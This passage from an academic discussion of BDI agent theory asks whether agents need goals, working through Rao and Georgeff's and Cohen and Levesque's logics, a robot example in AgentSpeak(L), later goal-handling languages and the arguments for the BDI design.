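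Herzig and Lorini require that the agent not expect the rest of the world to bring the result about. This rules out the sunrise as a goal but not the printing, since the station expects nobody else to print its forecast. They also adopt an axiom under which an agent has chosen whatever it is about to do. If an agent is about to act and doesn't believe that it is, the action is then among its choices but not its beliefs, which makes the action a non-trivial goal. Herzig and Lorini do not mention this consequence. An agent without preferences must therefore foresee each of its own actions just before it happens. The station does, but a device that failed to foresee one of its actions would count as having a goal.

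### The station as a set of trees

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, each world is a tree. The station can be modelled with two trees, one with rain and one without, each with a single branch on which the station prints at six and the sun comes up. Both trees are belief-accessible, goal-accessible and intention-accessible. Each tree is a sub-world of itself, so the model satisfies strong realism and the matching condition for intentions. In this model the station believes, wants and intends the same things, so it intends both that it prints at six and that the sun comes up.

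So far this is no improvement, but here beliefs don't limit which worlds can be goal-accessible. We can add a third tree, in which the station doesn't print and the sun doesn't rise, to the goal-accessible and intention-accessible worlds without adding it to the belief-accessible ones. The station still believes that it will print and that the sun will rise, but it no longer has either as a goal or intends either. It can still print, because AI3 requires agents to do what they intend but doesn't prevent them from doing other things. The same solution works for the hay fever case, where Ruth has an intention-accessible tree on which she doesn't sneeze.

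Rao and Georgeff prove more generally that an agent can believe something on every branch and at every moment without having it as a goal. Their proof uses goal-accessible trees that are not belief-accessible, as in the station's case. If every tree in a sufficiently varied model is goal-accessible, the station's only goals about the weather and the printer are logical truths. It also keeps some trivial goals about its own attitudes, which are the same in every tree. This can't happen in Cohen and Levesque's logic, where an agent's goals always include all of her beliefs.

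A modeller can create a non-trivial goal by pruning a tree. In the dentist example, cutting off the branch on which Ruth leaves her tooth alone gave her the goal that she inevitably have a filling, though she didn't believe that a filling was inevitable. Her goal that a filling be an option is trivial, because AI1 requires her to believe that it is one. Anyone searching for non-trivial goals in this logic therefore has to look at sentences about what is inevitable.

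### A contradiction in AI8

Rao and Georgeff's axiom that no intention lasts for ever causes a separate difficulty. It reads

AI8: INTEND(φ) → inevitable(eventually not INTEND(φ)).

Rao and Georgeff state the axiom for any φ, so φ can be a logical truth:

1. By necessitation, every agent intends "true" at every moment.
2. By AI8, there inevitably comes a moment at which the agent does not intend "true".
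3. By step 1, there is no such moment.

So no model satisfies AI8 as they wrote it. Their first theorems about blind, single-minded and open-minded agents rely on the axiom, and one can prove anything from contradictory axioms, including the opposite of those theorems. The 1991 paper states both the rule and the axiom but does not mention the contradiction.

Rao and Georgeff suggest a restriction that could remove the contradiction, although they propose it for another reason. They note that AI8 makes agents eventually drop even the intentions that correspond to maintenance goals, such as staying alive, and that restricting φ to action formulas would avoid this. If an action formula is a simple statement such as does(e), the restriction also removes the contradiction, because no such statement is a logical truth. If it can also be a compound such as "the agent does e or does not do e", the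 contradiction returns.

Restricting AI8 limits what Rao and Georgeff can prove about blindly committed agents. To prove that such an agent will come to believe that she has succeeded, they apply AI8 to her intention that p inevitably come about. With the restricted axiom, the proof covers at most the cases in which p is an action. An agent blindly committed to having a dry cellar could then keep that intention forever without ever believing that the cellar is dry.

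Rao and Georgeff describe AI8 as similar to Cohen and Levesque's assumption that no one pursues a goal forever, but that assumption avoids the problem. It requires only that the agent at some time not have LATER(p) as a goal. No sentence of the form LATER(p) is a logical truth, because p would have to be false at every moment and yet become true.

### Requiring that the outcome be in doubt

An obvious way to exclude the sunrise is to add a clause to the definition of an achievement goal, so that the agent must not believe that p is coming anyway:

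GOAL(LATER(p)) and BEL(not-p) and not BEL(LATER(p)).

The sunrise, the sneeze and the printing all fail this test. Paglieri and Castelfranchi include a similar test in their evaluation stage, where the agent must not believe the goal will come about by itself.

But the clause excludes too much to work as a definition of having a goal. If Ruth puts the kettle on and has no doubt that she will be drinking tea in five minutes, she drinks tea in every future she considers possible. By this definition, tea is not one of her goals, although it is the reason she is standing in the kitchen. An agent built on this definition would lose each goal as soon as it became confident of success, which is the mistake McDermott illustrated with Little Nell's rescuer.

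One could ask instead whether Ruth would believe in the tea if she set aside all her intentions. Van Zee and Doder's strong beliefs suit this question because they do not depend on the agent's intentions. But Van Zee and Doder take those intentions as given. Cohen and Levesque define intentions in terms of goals, so it would be circular for them to define goals using strong beliefs.

Branching worlds handle the kettle example better. Ruth's belief-accessible trees still have a branch on which she changes her mind and leaves the kettle alone. She expects to have tea but doesn't believe it is inevitable, so the goal stays non-trivial however confident she is.

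This works only until the moment of action. Given AI3 and AI4, an agent who intends to do something next also believes that she will attempt it. So if Ruth intends to press the switch at the very next moment, she intends the attempt and already believes it inevitable. She can still be unsure whether it will succeed and whether she will get her tea.

The test is therefore more reliable for showing that an agent has goals than for showing that it has none. If an agent has a non-trivial goal, the modeller has excluded some future that the agent considers possible. An agent without one may still be pursuing something, because Cohen and Levesque's logic represents an agent that is certain of getting everything it wants in the same way as the weather station.

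### Minimal models

Necessitation makes GOAL(true) unavoidable, but a logic can omit necessitation. Rao and Georgeff mention, as a partial remedy, changing the semantics to use the minimal models in Brian Chellas's textbook *Modal Logic* (1980).

In the models used so far, one set of worlds represents the agent's goals. A minimal model has a list of sets instead. Every sentence corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, and the agent has the sentence as a goal if that set is on her list. If N(w) is the list at world w, then

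GOAL(φ) is true in w if and only if {v : φ is true in v} is in N(w).

Suppose Ruth's list has one entry, the set of worlds in which her report is finished. Then finishing the report is one of her goals. "The report is finished or there is a flood" is not one of her goals, because it corresponds to a larger set, which isn't on the list. "True" isn't one either, because it corresponds to the set of all worlds, which also isn't on the list.

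The weather station can have an empty list. GOAL(φ) is then false for every φ, including logical truths, so the station has no goals. This is the opposite of the effect of an empty set of goal-accessible worlds, which made everything a goal.

Rao and Georgeff speak of giving up two principles, necessitation and the K axiom. The K axiom says that an agent who has the goals p and "if p then q" also has the goal q. To allow an agent without goals, we only need to give up necessitation. The K axiom and the requirement that goals be consistent apply only to agents who already have goals, so the station satisfies both automatically. We could even keep the rule that an agent wants every logical consequence of what she wants. Any agent with at least one goal would then also have GOAL(true), but the station would still have no goals.

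The effect on the rest of the logic differs between the two theories. Most of Rao and Georgeff's axioms can stay. AI1 and AI5 apply only to agents with goals. By AI6, an agent who intends something has the goal of intending it, so the station has no intentions either. It can still print, because AI3 permits actions that nobody intends. If intentions also have a list, nobody has to intend "true", and the contradiction in AI8 disappears without any restriction on φ.

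Cohen and Levesque's theory needs a larger change, because its realism axiom makes everything an agent believes one of its goals. Even a single belief would therefore give the station a goal. To describe a station that predicts the weather but has no goals, the modeller has to drop both realism and necessitation.

Minimal models also lose inferences that a modeller might want to keep. If Ruth has the goal of finishing her report and sending it, it no longer follows that she has the goal of finishing it. A modeller can restore such inferences one at a time by adding conditions on the lists, but has to choose and defend each condition.

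### A rule that every agent must want something

In the usual logics, GOAL(true) holds for every agent, but this is a defect of possible-worlds models rather than evidence that every agent wants something. The same rule, applied to belief, makes every agent believe all the theorems of logic, which Rao and Georgeff treat as a known defect of these models. The unavoidable goal disappears when the models change.

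The result that an agent can lack non-trivial goals is more robust, because it holds in both of the original logics and in minimal models. It shows that none of the published axioms requires an agent to prefer anything. It can't show that something without preferences should count as an agent, and anyone who thinks it shouldn't can add a requirement that agents have preferences.

The natural axiom for requiring an agent to have a goal it does not already believe to be true would be "there is some p such that GOAL(p) and not BEL(p)". Creel and his co-authors point out that the syntax of Cohen and Levesque's logic does not allow this, because the axiom quantifies over sentences. The requirement has to be a condition on the sets of worlds instead, that at least one belief-accessible world is not goal-accessible.

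In Cohen and Levesque's logic, this condition also excludes every agent who is certain about the whole future, including Singh's, even if she is trying to achieve something. Such an agent has only one belief-accessible time line. At least one line must be goal-accessible, and by realism it has to be that one, so no belief-accessible line falls outside the goal-accessible ones. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent who is certain of the facts can still have one tree with several branches, from which she prunes those she doesn't want.

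Whether to add the requirement depends on the application, which is also what Rao and Georgeff say about BDI axioms in general. A designer of air traffic software might reasonably require a non-trivial goal, since a controller with no preference among landing sequences would be useless, but someone modelling the weather station would have no reason to.

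## Does a BDI program need goals in order to run?

A BDI program runs by repeating a short loop, not by proving theorems in a BDI logic. Rao and Georgeff proposed this loop in 1995. They ruled out theorem proving because it can take any length of time, and a program that deals with aircraft in flight can't wait. The results about the GOAL operator therefore don't carry over to programs. Whether a program needs goals depends on what the steps of its loop use.

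### The interpreter loop

The program keeps three data structures, for beliefs, desires and intentions, and a queue of events. An event is a change that has already happened, either outside the program, such as a shift in the wind, or inside it. Each pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. The option generator reads the event queue and lists things the agent could do.
2. The deliberator selects some of these options.
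3. The program adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. If the agent now intends a basic action, the program performs it.
5. The program adds to the queue any outside events that have occurred in the meantime.
6. It drops the desires and intentions that it has satisfied.
7. It drops the desires and intentions that have become impossible.

The loop removes desires in its last two steps, but no step explicitly adds one. The option generator may use the desires, since every part of the program has access to them, but it starts from events. If the store of desires is empty, the last two steps have less to remove and the loop keeps running.

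Rao and Georgeff call this version an idealisation, because it requires proofs that no computer could be sure of finishing. Their practical version, a simplified form of the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), keeps the loop but restricts what the loop handles. Beliefs are plain facts about the present, without any "or" or "if". Each ready-made plan has a trigger, a precondition and a body that lists actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of plans, much like the stack an ordinary program uses when it pauses one procedure to run another. Rao and Georgeff describe no separate representation for desires. They also note that a plan can start either in response to a situation or because of its purpose, and only the second involves a goal.

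### Rao's robot

In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small formal language based on PRS and its successor dMARS. An AgentSpeak(L) agent consists of sets of beliefs, plans, events, intentions and actions, plus three functions that choose which event to handle, which plan to use and which intention to work on. It has no component for desires or goals. Goals appear inside plans, where an exclamation mark means "achieve this". When the program reaches such a line, the goal also appears among the events. Rao leaves it to an observer to describe the agent as having desires.

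His example is a robot on a road with four lanes, a to d. Waste paper appears in the lanes, and the robot has to put it in a bin without getting in the way of cars. It has three plans. In each one, the trigger comes before the colon, the conditions the robot must believe come next, and the steps follow the arrow. A plus sign marks something new. Apart from this punctuation, the versions below are in plain English.

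- P1: +waste is in lane X : the robot is in X and the bin is in Y ← pick up the waste; !the robot is in Y; drop the waste
- P2: +!the robot is in X : the robot is already in X ← do nothing
- P3: +!the robot is in X : the robot is in a different lane, Y, and Z is a lane next to Y with no car in it ← move from Y to Z; !the robot is in X

If waste appears in the robot's own lane, the robot follows P1: it picks up the waste, gets to the bin's lane and drops it there. P2 and P3 are for getting to a lane. If the robot is already there, P2 does nothing. Otherwise P3 moves the robot to a neighbouring lane that has no car and sets the same goal again.

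In each cycle the program takes one event and finds the plans whose triggers match it. It keeps those whose conditions hold according to its beliefs, and chooses one. If the event came from outside, the chosen plan starts a new stack. If the event is a goal that another plan set, the chosen plan goes on top of that plan's stack. The program then carries out one step of the top plan on some stack. Suppose that waste appears in lane b, where the robot is, that the bin is in lane d, and that there are no cars:

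| Cycle | Event | Plan chosen | Stack, from the bottom up | Step carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waste has appeared in b | P1 | P1 | pick up the waste |
| 2 | none | none | P1 | set the goal of being in d |
| 3 | new goal: be in d | P3 | P1, P3 | move from b to c |
| 4 | the robot is now in c | none matches | P1, P3 | set the goal of being in d |
| 5 | new goal: be in d | P3 | P1, P3, P3 | move from c to d |
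| 6 | the robot is now in d | none matches | P1, P3, P3 | set the goal of being in d |
| 7 | new goal: be in d | P2 | P1, P3, P3, P2 | nothing left to do |

The program then removes the finished plans one after another until only P1 is left, and the robot drops the waste in the bin.

The whole stack is a single intention, which lasts from cycle 1 until the waste is in the bin. The goal of being in lane d lasts for much less time. It is an event until the program chooses a plan for it, and after that it remains only as the trigger of a plan on the stack. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, describe goals in PRS and AgentSpeak(L) as volatile events with no explicit representation.

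The program adopts P1 because it has come to believe that there is waste in the lane, not to achieve a goal. Nothing in the program specifies that lanes should be clean.

### A robot without goals

Suppose we give the robot a bin of its own, so that it no longer has to travel. It can then work with two plans:

- Q1: +waste is in lane X : the robot is in X ← pick up the waste; drop the waste
- Q2: +a car is in lane X : the robot is in X, and Z is a lane next to X with no car in it ← move from X to Z

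When waste appears in the robot's lane, the program puts Q1 on a new stack, which is an intention in AgentSpeak(L). The robot picks up the waste, with the second step still to come. If a car arrives before the robot has dropped the waste into its bin, Q2 starts a second intention, and the program must select which to run first. But neither plan contains an exclamation mark, so the program never creates a goal. If a user sent it one, no plan would have a matching trigger.

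We could program the trip to a distant bin in the same way. Once the robot is carrying waste, each report of its new position can trigger a plan to move one lane further, and a report that it has reached the bin's lane can trigger a plan to drop the waste. As long as nothing goes wrong, this robot makes the same movements as Rao's, but through a series of one-step intentions instead of a single intention that lasts for the whole trip.

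So an AgentSpeak(L) program can run and form intentions without ever holding what the language calls a goal. Whoever wrote Q1 presumably wanted clean lanes, and the robot exists to serve that purpose. On Castelfranchi's definition, this doesn't give the robot a goal, because a goal must be represented inside the agent whose behaviour it directs, and no part of this program represents a clean lane. A heart similarly has the purpose of pumping blood, but few people would say that it has this as a goal.

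The second step of Q1 is a better candidate for a goal. While it waits on the stack, it determines what the robot will do next, so in the same broad sense the robot has a goal of dropping the waste. This goal lacks Castelfranchi's second layer, the outcome that motivates the action. Counting a waiting step as a goal would also mean that a word processor has goals, because ordinary software is full of waiting steps.

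The missing layer matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the robot's gripper slips and the waste stays on the road. The robot continues to the next step with nothing to drop into its bin. No new event follows, because the robot already believed there was waste in the lane and that belief hasn't changed. The designer's purpose has failed, but the program can't detect the failure because it has no record of that purpose.

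Real systems also contain purposes of this kind. OASIS, the working version of Rao and Georgeff's air traffic program, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. Its designers gave the aircraft agents only the plans that used the least fuel. The agents have a desired arrival time, but they save fuel because the designers left out the wasteful options, and they would do so even if saving fuel appeared nowhere in the program.

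### Goals as calls and goals as states

Goals of the kind in Rao's own robot program work like procedure calls, even though "the robot is in lane d" describes a state of the world. The program uses the goal's name only to find plans with a matching trigger, and the programmer has written the test for arrival into the conditions of P2. If we replace the goal "!the robot is in Y" with "!job 7 for Y", and make the same change wherever the goal occurs in P2 and P3, the robot behaves exactly as before.

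According to Braubach and Pokahr, PRS also checks whether a goal is already achieved before running any plan for it.

Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, distinguish procedural goals, which are tasks to carry out, such as drinking water, from declarative goals, which are states to reach, such as not being thirsty. The theories of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff are about declarative goals, whereas most of the programming languages that followed used procedural ones.

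Several later languages set out to close this gap. In 3APL, which Koen Hindriks and colleagues published in 1999, an agent's goals were at first programs to execute, and later versions added goals that describe states. Hindriks and colleagues designed another language, GOAL, around such descriptions from the start. A GOAL agent stores its goals as logical sentences and removes one when it comes to believe that the sentence is true. The language CAN, from 2002, combines the two kinds in a single construct:

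Goal(s, !e, f).

This tells the agent to reach the state s by using its plans for the task e, and to give up if f becomes true. Sardina and Padgham use it to rewrite Rao's example. If a robot believes that the room is dirty and that it isn't busy, it may adopt

Goal(the room is not dirty, !clean, the robot has other work).

If its gripper slips and this robot knows the room is still dirty, it tries again, because it has a record of the state the cleaning was meant to achieve.

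### The shop has no soda

Sardina and Padgham show why this matters with the example of an agent who wants to quench her thirst. She decides to buy a can of soda, walks to the shop and finds that soda has sold out, although there is plenty of bottled water.

An AgentSpeak(L) agent may drop the whole intention at this point, including the goal of quenching her thirst, because she cannot take the next step. Rao's robot may likewise drop its intention while still holding the waste, because P3 doesn't apply if a car is in the next lane when the robot needs to move.

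An agent does not need represented goals in order to switch to water. Many BDI systems can try another plan when one fails, even if "quench thirst" is only the name of a task with two plans attached. Procedural and represented goals lead to different behavior in other cases. If the agent drinks the water and is still thirsty, a procedural goal ends because the plan has finished, whereas a CAN agent keeps the goal and tries again. If a friend gives the agent lemonade on the way to the shop, an agent with a procedural goal still goes on to buy soda, because no step of the plan has failed. An agent that has stored the state "not thirsty" can detect that it has reached that state.

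Representing goals can also make an agent persist too long. Suppose the thirsty agent is programmed in CAN with "I have a can of soda" as a represented goal. She has no soda, and none of the programmer's listed conditions for giving up has been met. CAN therefore restarts the goal, and she may stay in the shop until the next delivery.

In CANPLAN2, the language Sardina and Padgham propose, the agent deals with this by taking into account what each goal is for. She restarts the soda goal only if that would give her another way to get soda. If it wouldn't, the soda goal is blocked, and she goes up one level and looks for another way to quench her thirst. She finds the plan for buying water and drops the soda goal. If there had been no water either, she would have kept the goal of quenching her thirst and waited.

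Sardina and Padgham call a CANPLAN2 agent single-minded if it is pursuing no represented goal that it believes it has achieved or whose failure condition has been met. They prove that an agent that starts out single-minded remains so after each cycle. They don't extend the definition to procedural goals, because the program doesn't generally record why it is carrying out a task. An agent with no represented goals is also single-minded, since it has none that could violate the definition.

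CANPLAN2 does not require represented goals. But a new intention can begin only with a represented goal or a task that arrives from outside, and both count as goals in the language. To run our robot with its own bin in CANPLAN2, we would have to present the appearance of waste as a task, "deal with the waste". Sardina and Padgham call an intention that begins with such a task "reactive", and the agent can drop it as soon as it is blocked.

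### Goals without plans

In PRS a goal lasts only while the program is looking for or carrying out plans to achieve it. Braubach and Pokahr say this limits the program in several ways. It can't set a goal aside and return to it, or cancel one because circumstances have changed. It can't detect conflicts between goals, so the programmer has to prevent them. A plan can set only one subgoal at a time, and then has to wait until the program has dealt with it.

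Jadex, the system that Braubach and Pokahr use, stores goals separately from plans and events. An adopted goal is in one of three states. It is active if the agent is pursuing it, an option if the agent has decided not to pursue it for now, and suspended if it doesn't make sense in the current circumstances.

Their extension allows a goal to be active even when the agent has no plan for it. They distinguish long-term goals, for which the agent expects to find a plan eventually, from interest goals, which it expects never to be able to help achieve, as when someone wants her football team to win. They reject defining a goal as something the agent has chosen to put effort into, because an agent may have a goal it has no means of pursuing.

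An interest goal can still affect what the agent does, because while it is active, the agent won't take up a conflicting goal unless the new goal is more important. For example, a trading agent that wants a partner's bid to succeed would not bid for the same item. Our robot with its own bin has intentions but no goals in the language's sense, while a Jadex agent can have an active goal and no intention that serves it.

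### AGENT-0

The robot without goals is an unusual program in a language that provides for goals, whereas *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) describes a language, AGENT-0, that doesn't provide for them. An AGENT-0 agent has beliefs, capabilities and commitments, and a decision is a commitment to oneself. Shoham acknowledges that this leaves out motivation. He assumes only that the agent's beliefs, commitments and capabilities are consistent, and argues that the concept of an agent and the usefulness of programming with agents require nothing more.

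On each pass through the loop, the agent reads its messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and then carries out any commitments whose time has come. It can commit only to actions that it can perform directly, so it can't commit to achieving a result that would require planning. The program consists mainly of rules about when to accept a commitment. The programmer doesn't know most of the actions when writing these rules, because other agents request them later.

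Shoham's sample program acts as an airline clerk. The clerk books a passenger on a flight by committing itself to issue a boarding pass one hour before departure. It accepts a request if it believes seats are left and it has not already promised the passenger a pass for another flight at the same time. When it accepts, it also reduces its count of free seats by one.

In the sample exchange, a passenger called Smith asks for an 8:30 flight to New York. The clerk neither commits to booking it nor explains why, so Smith has to ask whether he has a booking. Told that he doesn't, he asks for the ten o'clock flight and gets it. A clerk with the goal of getting Smith to New York could have offered him the later flight. In this program only Smith has that goal, and he has to find another way to achieve it himself.

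Shoham distinguishes deciding to act from deciding to pursue a goal, which he takes to be Cohen and Levesque's subject. In his logic, an agent who decides on something believes that it will happen, but an agent can also believe that something will happen without deciding on it, as a weather station can with the sunrise.

AGENT-0 is weaker evidence about BDI programs than the robot is, because Shoham presents his three components as an alternative to belief, desire and intention. He considers them more modest and more basic, and he expected later versions to add desires, intentions and plans. His clerk does show that a program with no goals of its own can make and keep promises if somebody else makes the requests.

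### Who supplies the goals when part of the program learns

Researchers have begun to build learned components, including large language models, into BDI programs. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers and sorts them by the part of the BDI design where the learning takes place. Of these, 81 concern how the agent represents its beliefs or plans its actions. Half of the 98 use a language model. Some of the papers never mention BDI, and Agiollo and Omicini themselves match the components in those papers to beliefs or desires.

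In many of these systems the learned component supplies beliefs. A 2021 program by Montagna and colleagues, written in Jason, an extended version of AgentSpeak(L), uses a decision tree to suggest actions. The suggestions enter the program as beliefs, and the agent either follows them or relies on knowledge that experts have written into it. A system built by de Mello and colleagues in 2024 uses a neural network to interpret what the agent perceives, and the choice of plan depends on the result. Such a component can set off a plan like P1, which needs only a belief as its trigger. It influences when the agent acts and which plan it uses, but the programmer still decides what the plans are for.

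Far fewer papers deal with desires. The survey's text counts six, although its table lists fifteen. Several describe models that infer what another agent wants. An agent could use such a model without acquiring a goal, because it gains a belief about someone else's desires. In other systems, a language model plans from a stored record of the agent's experience, and Agiollo and Omicini treat the desires as implicit in that process. They remark that most of these papers say little about how desires are modelled.

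The clearest cases are two 2025 systems, one by Frering and colleagues and one by Gatti and colleagues, in which people supply the goals. A person tells the agent in ordinary language what she wants, and a language model turns the request into a goal for the BDI program. The program then finds a plan by purely symbolic means, without generating options of its own. Language processing is also used to explain to people what the agent is doing.

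None of the 98 papers uses learning for option generation, the first step of the 1995 loop, though Agiollo and Omicini read only the first five pages of results for each search and may have missed some work. They suspect that learning is not used for this step because it is unreliable, since a language model that makes things up could lead an agent to consider irrelevant intentions. They suggest letting a model propose options and having a symbolic component check them before the agent adopts any. They point out that many recent agents have no separate step for generating options, because a single learned model does everything from reading the input to choosing the action. If such an agent comes up with a purpose of its own, it does so inside the model, so its designers have no list of options to inspect.

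## Do the arguments for the BDI design assume that the agent has goals?

A BDI program can clear litter without holding a goal, so its loop gives no reason to think that agents need goals. The arguments for the design might give one. In 1995 Rao and Georgeff argued that systems that work in a certain kind of environment need beliefs, desires and intentions, but they did not claim that these three are enough. Decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that a system needs all three, while sociologists and researchers in distributed AI doubted that three were enough.

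### Managing the traffic at an airport

Their example is again an air traffic system, which puts arriving aircraft in order and gives the pilots directions for keeping to it. Such a system and its surroundings have six features:

| Feature | At the airport | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The environment can develop in many ways | the wind changes unpredictably | a tree of possible futures; beliefs |
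| 2. The system can act in many ways | it can ask an aircraft to change speed, take a longer or shorter path, or hold | the tree |
| 3. The system can have many objectives at once | land flight QF001 at 19:00 and QF003 at 19:01, and make the most of the runway | desires |
| 4. The best action depends on the environment and not on the system's internal state | the right path depends on the wind | beliefs and desires |
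| 5. No single reading reveals the whole environment | some aircraft report the wind at some places and times | beliefs |
| 6. The environment changes about as fast as the system can compute and act | the wind shifts while the system works out a landing order | intentions |

The first two features let Rao and Georgeff draw the situation as a tree, with some forks for the system's choices and others for chance. The system needs a rule for choosing among its options, which they call a selection function. Feature 4 means that this function needs information about the environment. Features 1 and 5 mean that the system has to store that information and keep it up to date, because a wind report from one aircraft is useful for the next only if the system has stored it. This stored information is the system's beliefs. The selection function also needs information about what the system is supposed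 to achieve and how much each objective matters, and this information is the system's desires.

A decision theorist could accept everything so far. The disagreement begins with feature 6, because the wind may change while an aircraft is following the path the system has chosen. Under decision theory, the system should run the selection function again after every change, whereas an ordinary computer program, once started, carries on to the end. Recalculating takes time, during which the wind may change again, but carrying on may keep an aircraft on a path that no longer allows it to arrive on time. Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the chosen course of action as the system's intention and reconsider it only after a significant change.

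This works only if the system can tell immediately which changes might be significant, as Rao and Georgeff assume. If finding that out took as long as a new calculation, storing the old result would save no time.

### Where the objectives come from

Feature 3 refers to "many different objectives that the system is asked to accomplish", so the argument assumes that the system has goals. It shows that a system with objectives needs information about them, but not that every agent must have objectives. This doesn't weaken it as a reply to decision theorists, who also start from what an agent values.

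The argument also relies on objectives to justify giving a system the other two attitudes, beliefs and intentions. Feature 4 concerns the actions that best achieve the objectives, and an outdated course of action is a problem only because it may fail to achieve them. By the same reasoning, a weather station should store its readings only because somebody wants a forecast.

The phrase "is asked to" also suggests that the objectives belong to the people who run the airport. The system has to take them into account, but Rao and Georgeff remark that a system can generate its objectives, or their priorities, whenever it needs them, so desires, unlike beliefs, don't require a stored state. For example, if the airport loses one point for every minute an aircraft is late, the system can use this formula to score any landing order without storing a list of objectives.

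The remark is right about a fixed formula. But if a controller tells the system only once that QF003 has a sick passenger and must land first, the system has to remember this, just as it has to remember a wind report. Whether desires need storage therefore depends on whether the objectives change and whether the system can look them up again.

Some later designs state explicitly where the goals come from. *Empowering BDI Agents with Generalised Decision-Making* (Fraga Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2024) proposes an architecture in which the designer specifies the goals and the agent works out the plans. Each desire is a potential goal, with a condition for when it is relevant and a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The agent commits to some of its desires and makes plans to achieve them. If the designer supplied no desires, the agent would still sense its environment but would have nothing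 to plan for.

### Turning a decision tree into worlds

Rao and Georgeff also show how to get from decision theory to the possible worlds of their logic. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013, first presented in 1991), they use the example of Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. Phil can stand for the House again, stand for the Senate, or retire. He is sure to keep his House seat if he stands for it, which is worth 200 to him. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300, and losing the Senate race is worth 100.

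To keep the tree small, suppose that retiring is worth 0 and that Phil has a 40 per cent chance of winning the Senate race. The expected value of standing for the Senate is then

0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 100 = 180,

so he does better to stay in the House.

The conversion removes the element of chance by copying the tree once for each way things could turn out. In one copy Phil would win a Senate race, and in the other he would lose it. Only his own choices remain as branches:

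| | He would win (probability 0.4) | He would lose (probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-accessible worlds | House, Senate, retire | House, Senate, retire |
| Goal-accessible worlds | House (200), Senate (300) | House (200), Senate (100) |
| Intention-accessible worlds | House | House |

The probabilities belong to the belief-accessible worlds and the payoffs to the goal-accessible ones. The pruning works as in the dentist example. Retiring is not one of Phil's goals, and his decision rule then selects the House. The House is not the branch with the highest payoff in the first copy, but Phil doesn't know which copy he is in, so the rule has to evaluate both together before it removes any branches.

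In Rao and Georgeff's version, Phil can also commission an opinion poll. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that voters say yes to his standing for the Senate, and that he would win 70 per cent of the time after a yes and 20 per cent after a no. Standing for the Senate is then worth 240 after a yes and 140 after a no, while standing for the House is worth 200. If he takes the poll and then chooses the better option, he can expect 0.4 × 240 + 0.6 × 200 = 216. He therefore intends to take the poll, then stand for the Senate if the answer is yes and for the House if it is no. The more cautious maximin rule judges each option by its worst outcome, and under it he intends to stand for the House whatever the poll says. The same beliefs and payoffs can thus lead to different intentions under different decision rules.

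One step in the conversion makes an agent's goals depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale. In 1995 Rao and Georgeff say that they can delete every branch with a payoff of zero from the desire-accessible worlds "without loss of generality". But subtracting 100 from all of Phil's payoffs doesn't change what he should do. Without the poll, the House is then worth 100 and the Senate 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 0 = 80, so he still prefers the House. The branch with a payoff of zero is now the lost Senate race, while retiring is worth −100. Deleting the zero branch would make retirement an option in all of his goal-accessible worlds and the Senate an option in only one. Having the option of retiring would become a goal of Phil's, and having the option of the Senate would no longer be one, although his preferences are the same.

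To prevent this, zero has to mean that a branch achieves none of the agent's objectives. Rao and Georgeff begin by labelling each path with the objectives it achieves, so both their argument and their conversion assume that the agent has goals. They then discard the numbers, because designers often can't estimate them well, and treat each proposition as either desired or not desired.

### If thinking took no time

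The argument for intentions depends on the fact that calculation takes time. Suppose an agent could run its selection function instantly after every change. A stored intention would then be redundant if it agreed with the new calculation, and worse by the agent's own standards if it disagreed. Such an agent would still need beliefs and desires but, as far as this argument goes, no intentions. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on how BDI agents should revise their intentions, likewise follows Bratman in treating intentions as a remedy for limited time and computing power.

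Leask's example is a rover collecting rock samples on Mars that notices an interesting rock on the way. It must work out whether it can reach the rock, whether it has room for it, and whether taking it would mean leaving another behind. In the idealised version of Leask's model, the agent ranks together all the ways of carrying out its plans. In the practical version, it samples only some of them. In both versions, the rover starts with the task of collecting rocks.

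Bratman's other reason for forming intentions, that people need to coordinate, would still apply even if calculation took no time or effort. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, compare two people invited to dinner. One promises to come. The other says it depends on how much they want dinner and how much they hate the traffic. Even if the second guest could work out the best choice instantly, the host could not, because the host doesn't know what the guest will want or what the roads will be like. A commitment makes the guest predictable to someone who lacks that information. A maximising agent could seek the same benefit by valuing predictability, but it would then have a reason to behave as if it were committed.

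### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used simulations to study how often an agent should reconsider when thinking takes time. They simplified Tileworld, a computer-simulated grid in which an agent pushes tiles into holes. In their version, the agent scores by moving onto a hole, and holes appear and disappear at random. The agent always knows where the holes are and plans a route to one hole at a time. A cautious agent reconsiders after every step, whereas a bold agent completes its current plan first.

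Suppose that a step takes one unit of time, planning takes two, and a hole is six steps away. The bold agent plans once and arrives at time 8. The cautious agent plans before each step, so it arrives at time 18. If the hole lasts until time 10, only the bold agent scores. But if the hole disappears at time 3, the bold agent has taken one step and still walks the other five, while the cautious agent notices at once and can choose another hole. If planning took no time, both would reach a lasting hole at time 6, and the cautious agent would also avoid walking to holes that have disappeared.

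Simari and Parsons report in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* that performance in Kinny and Georgeff's simulations depended on how often the agent reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew, and how reliably its actions worked. In 1995 Rao and Georgeff cited the simulations to support their claim that an agent can strike a balance between reconsidering too much and too little.

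This experimental design is strong because the experimenter can change the commitment strategy without changing the task, and so can attribute a difference in score to commitment. The agents always have the goal of reaching holes. The simulations can therefore show how firmly an agent should hold an intention in a given world, but not whether an agent needs a goal.

Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge later tried other ways of deciding when to reconsider. In 2001, with Simon Parsons, they used a Markov decision process to optimise that decision. But Simari and Parsons point out that all this work compared commitment strategies only with one another. Nobody had measured how far the BDI agents fell short of the best possible performance.

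### An agent with an answer for every situation

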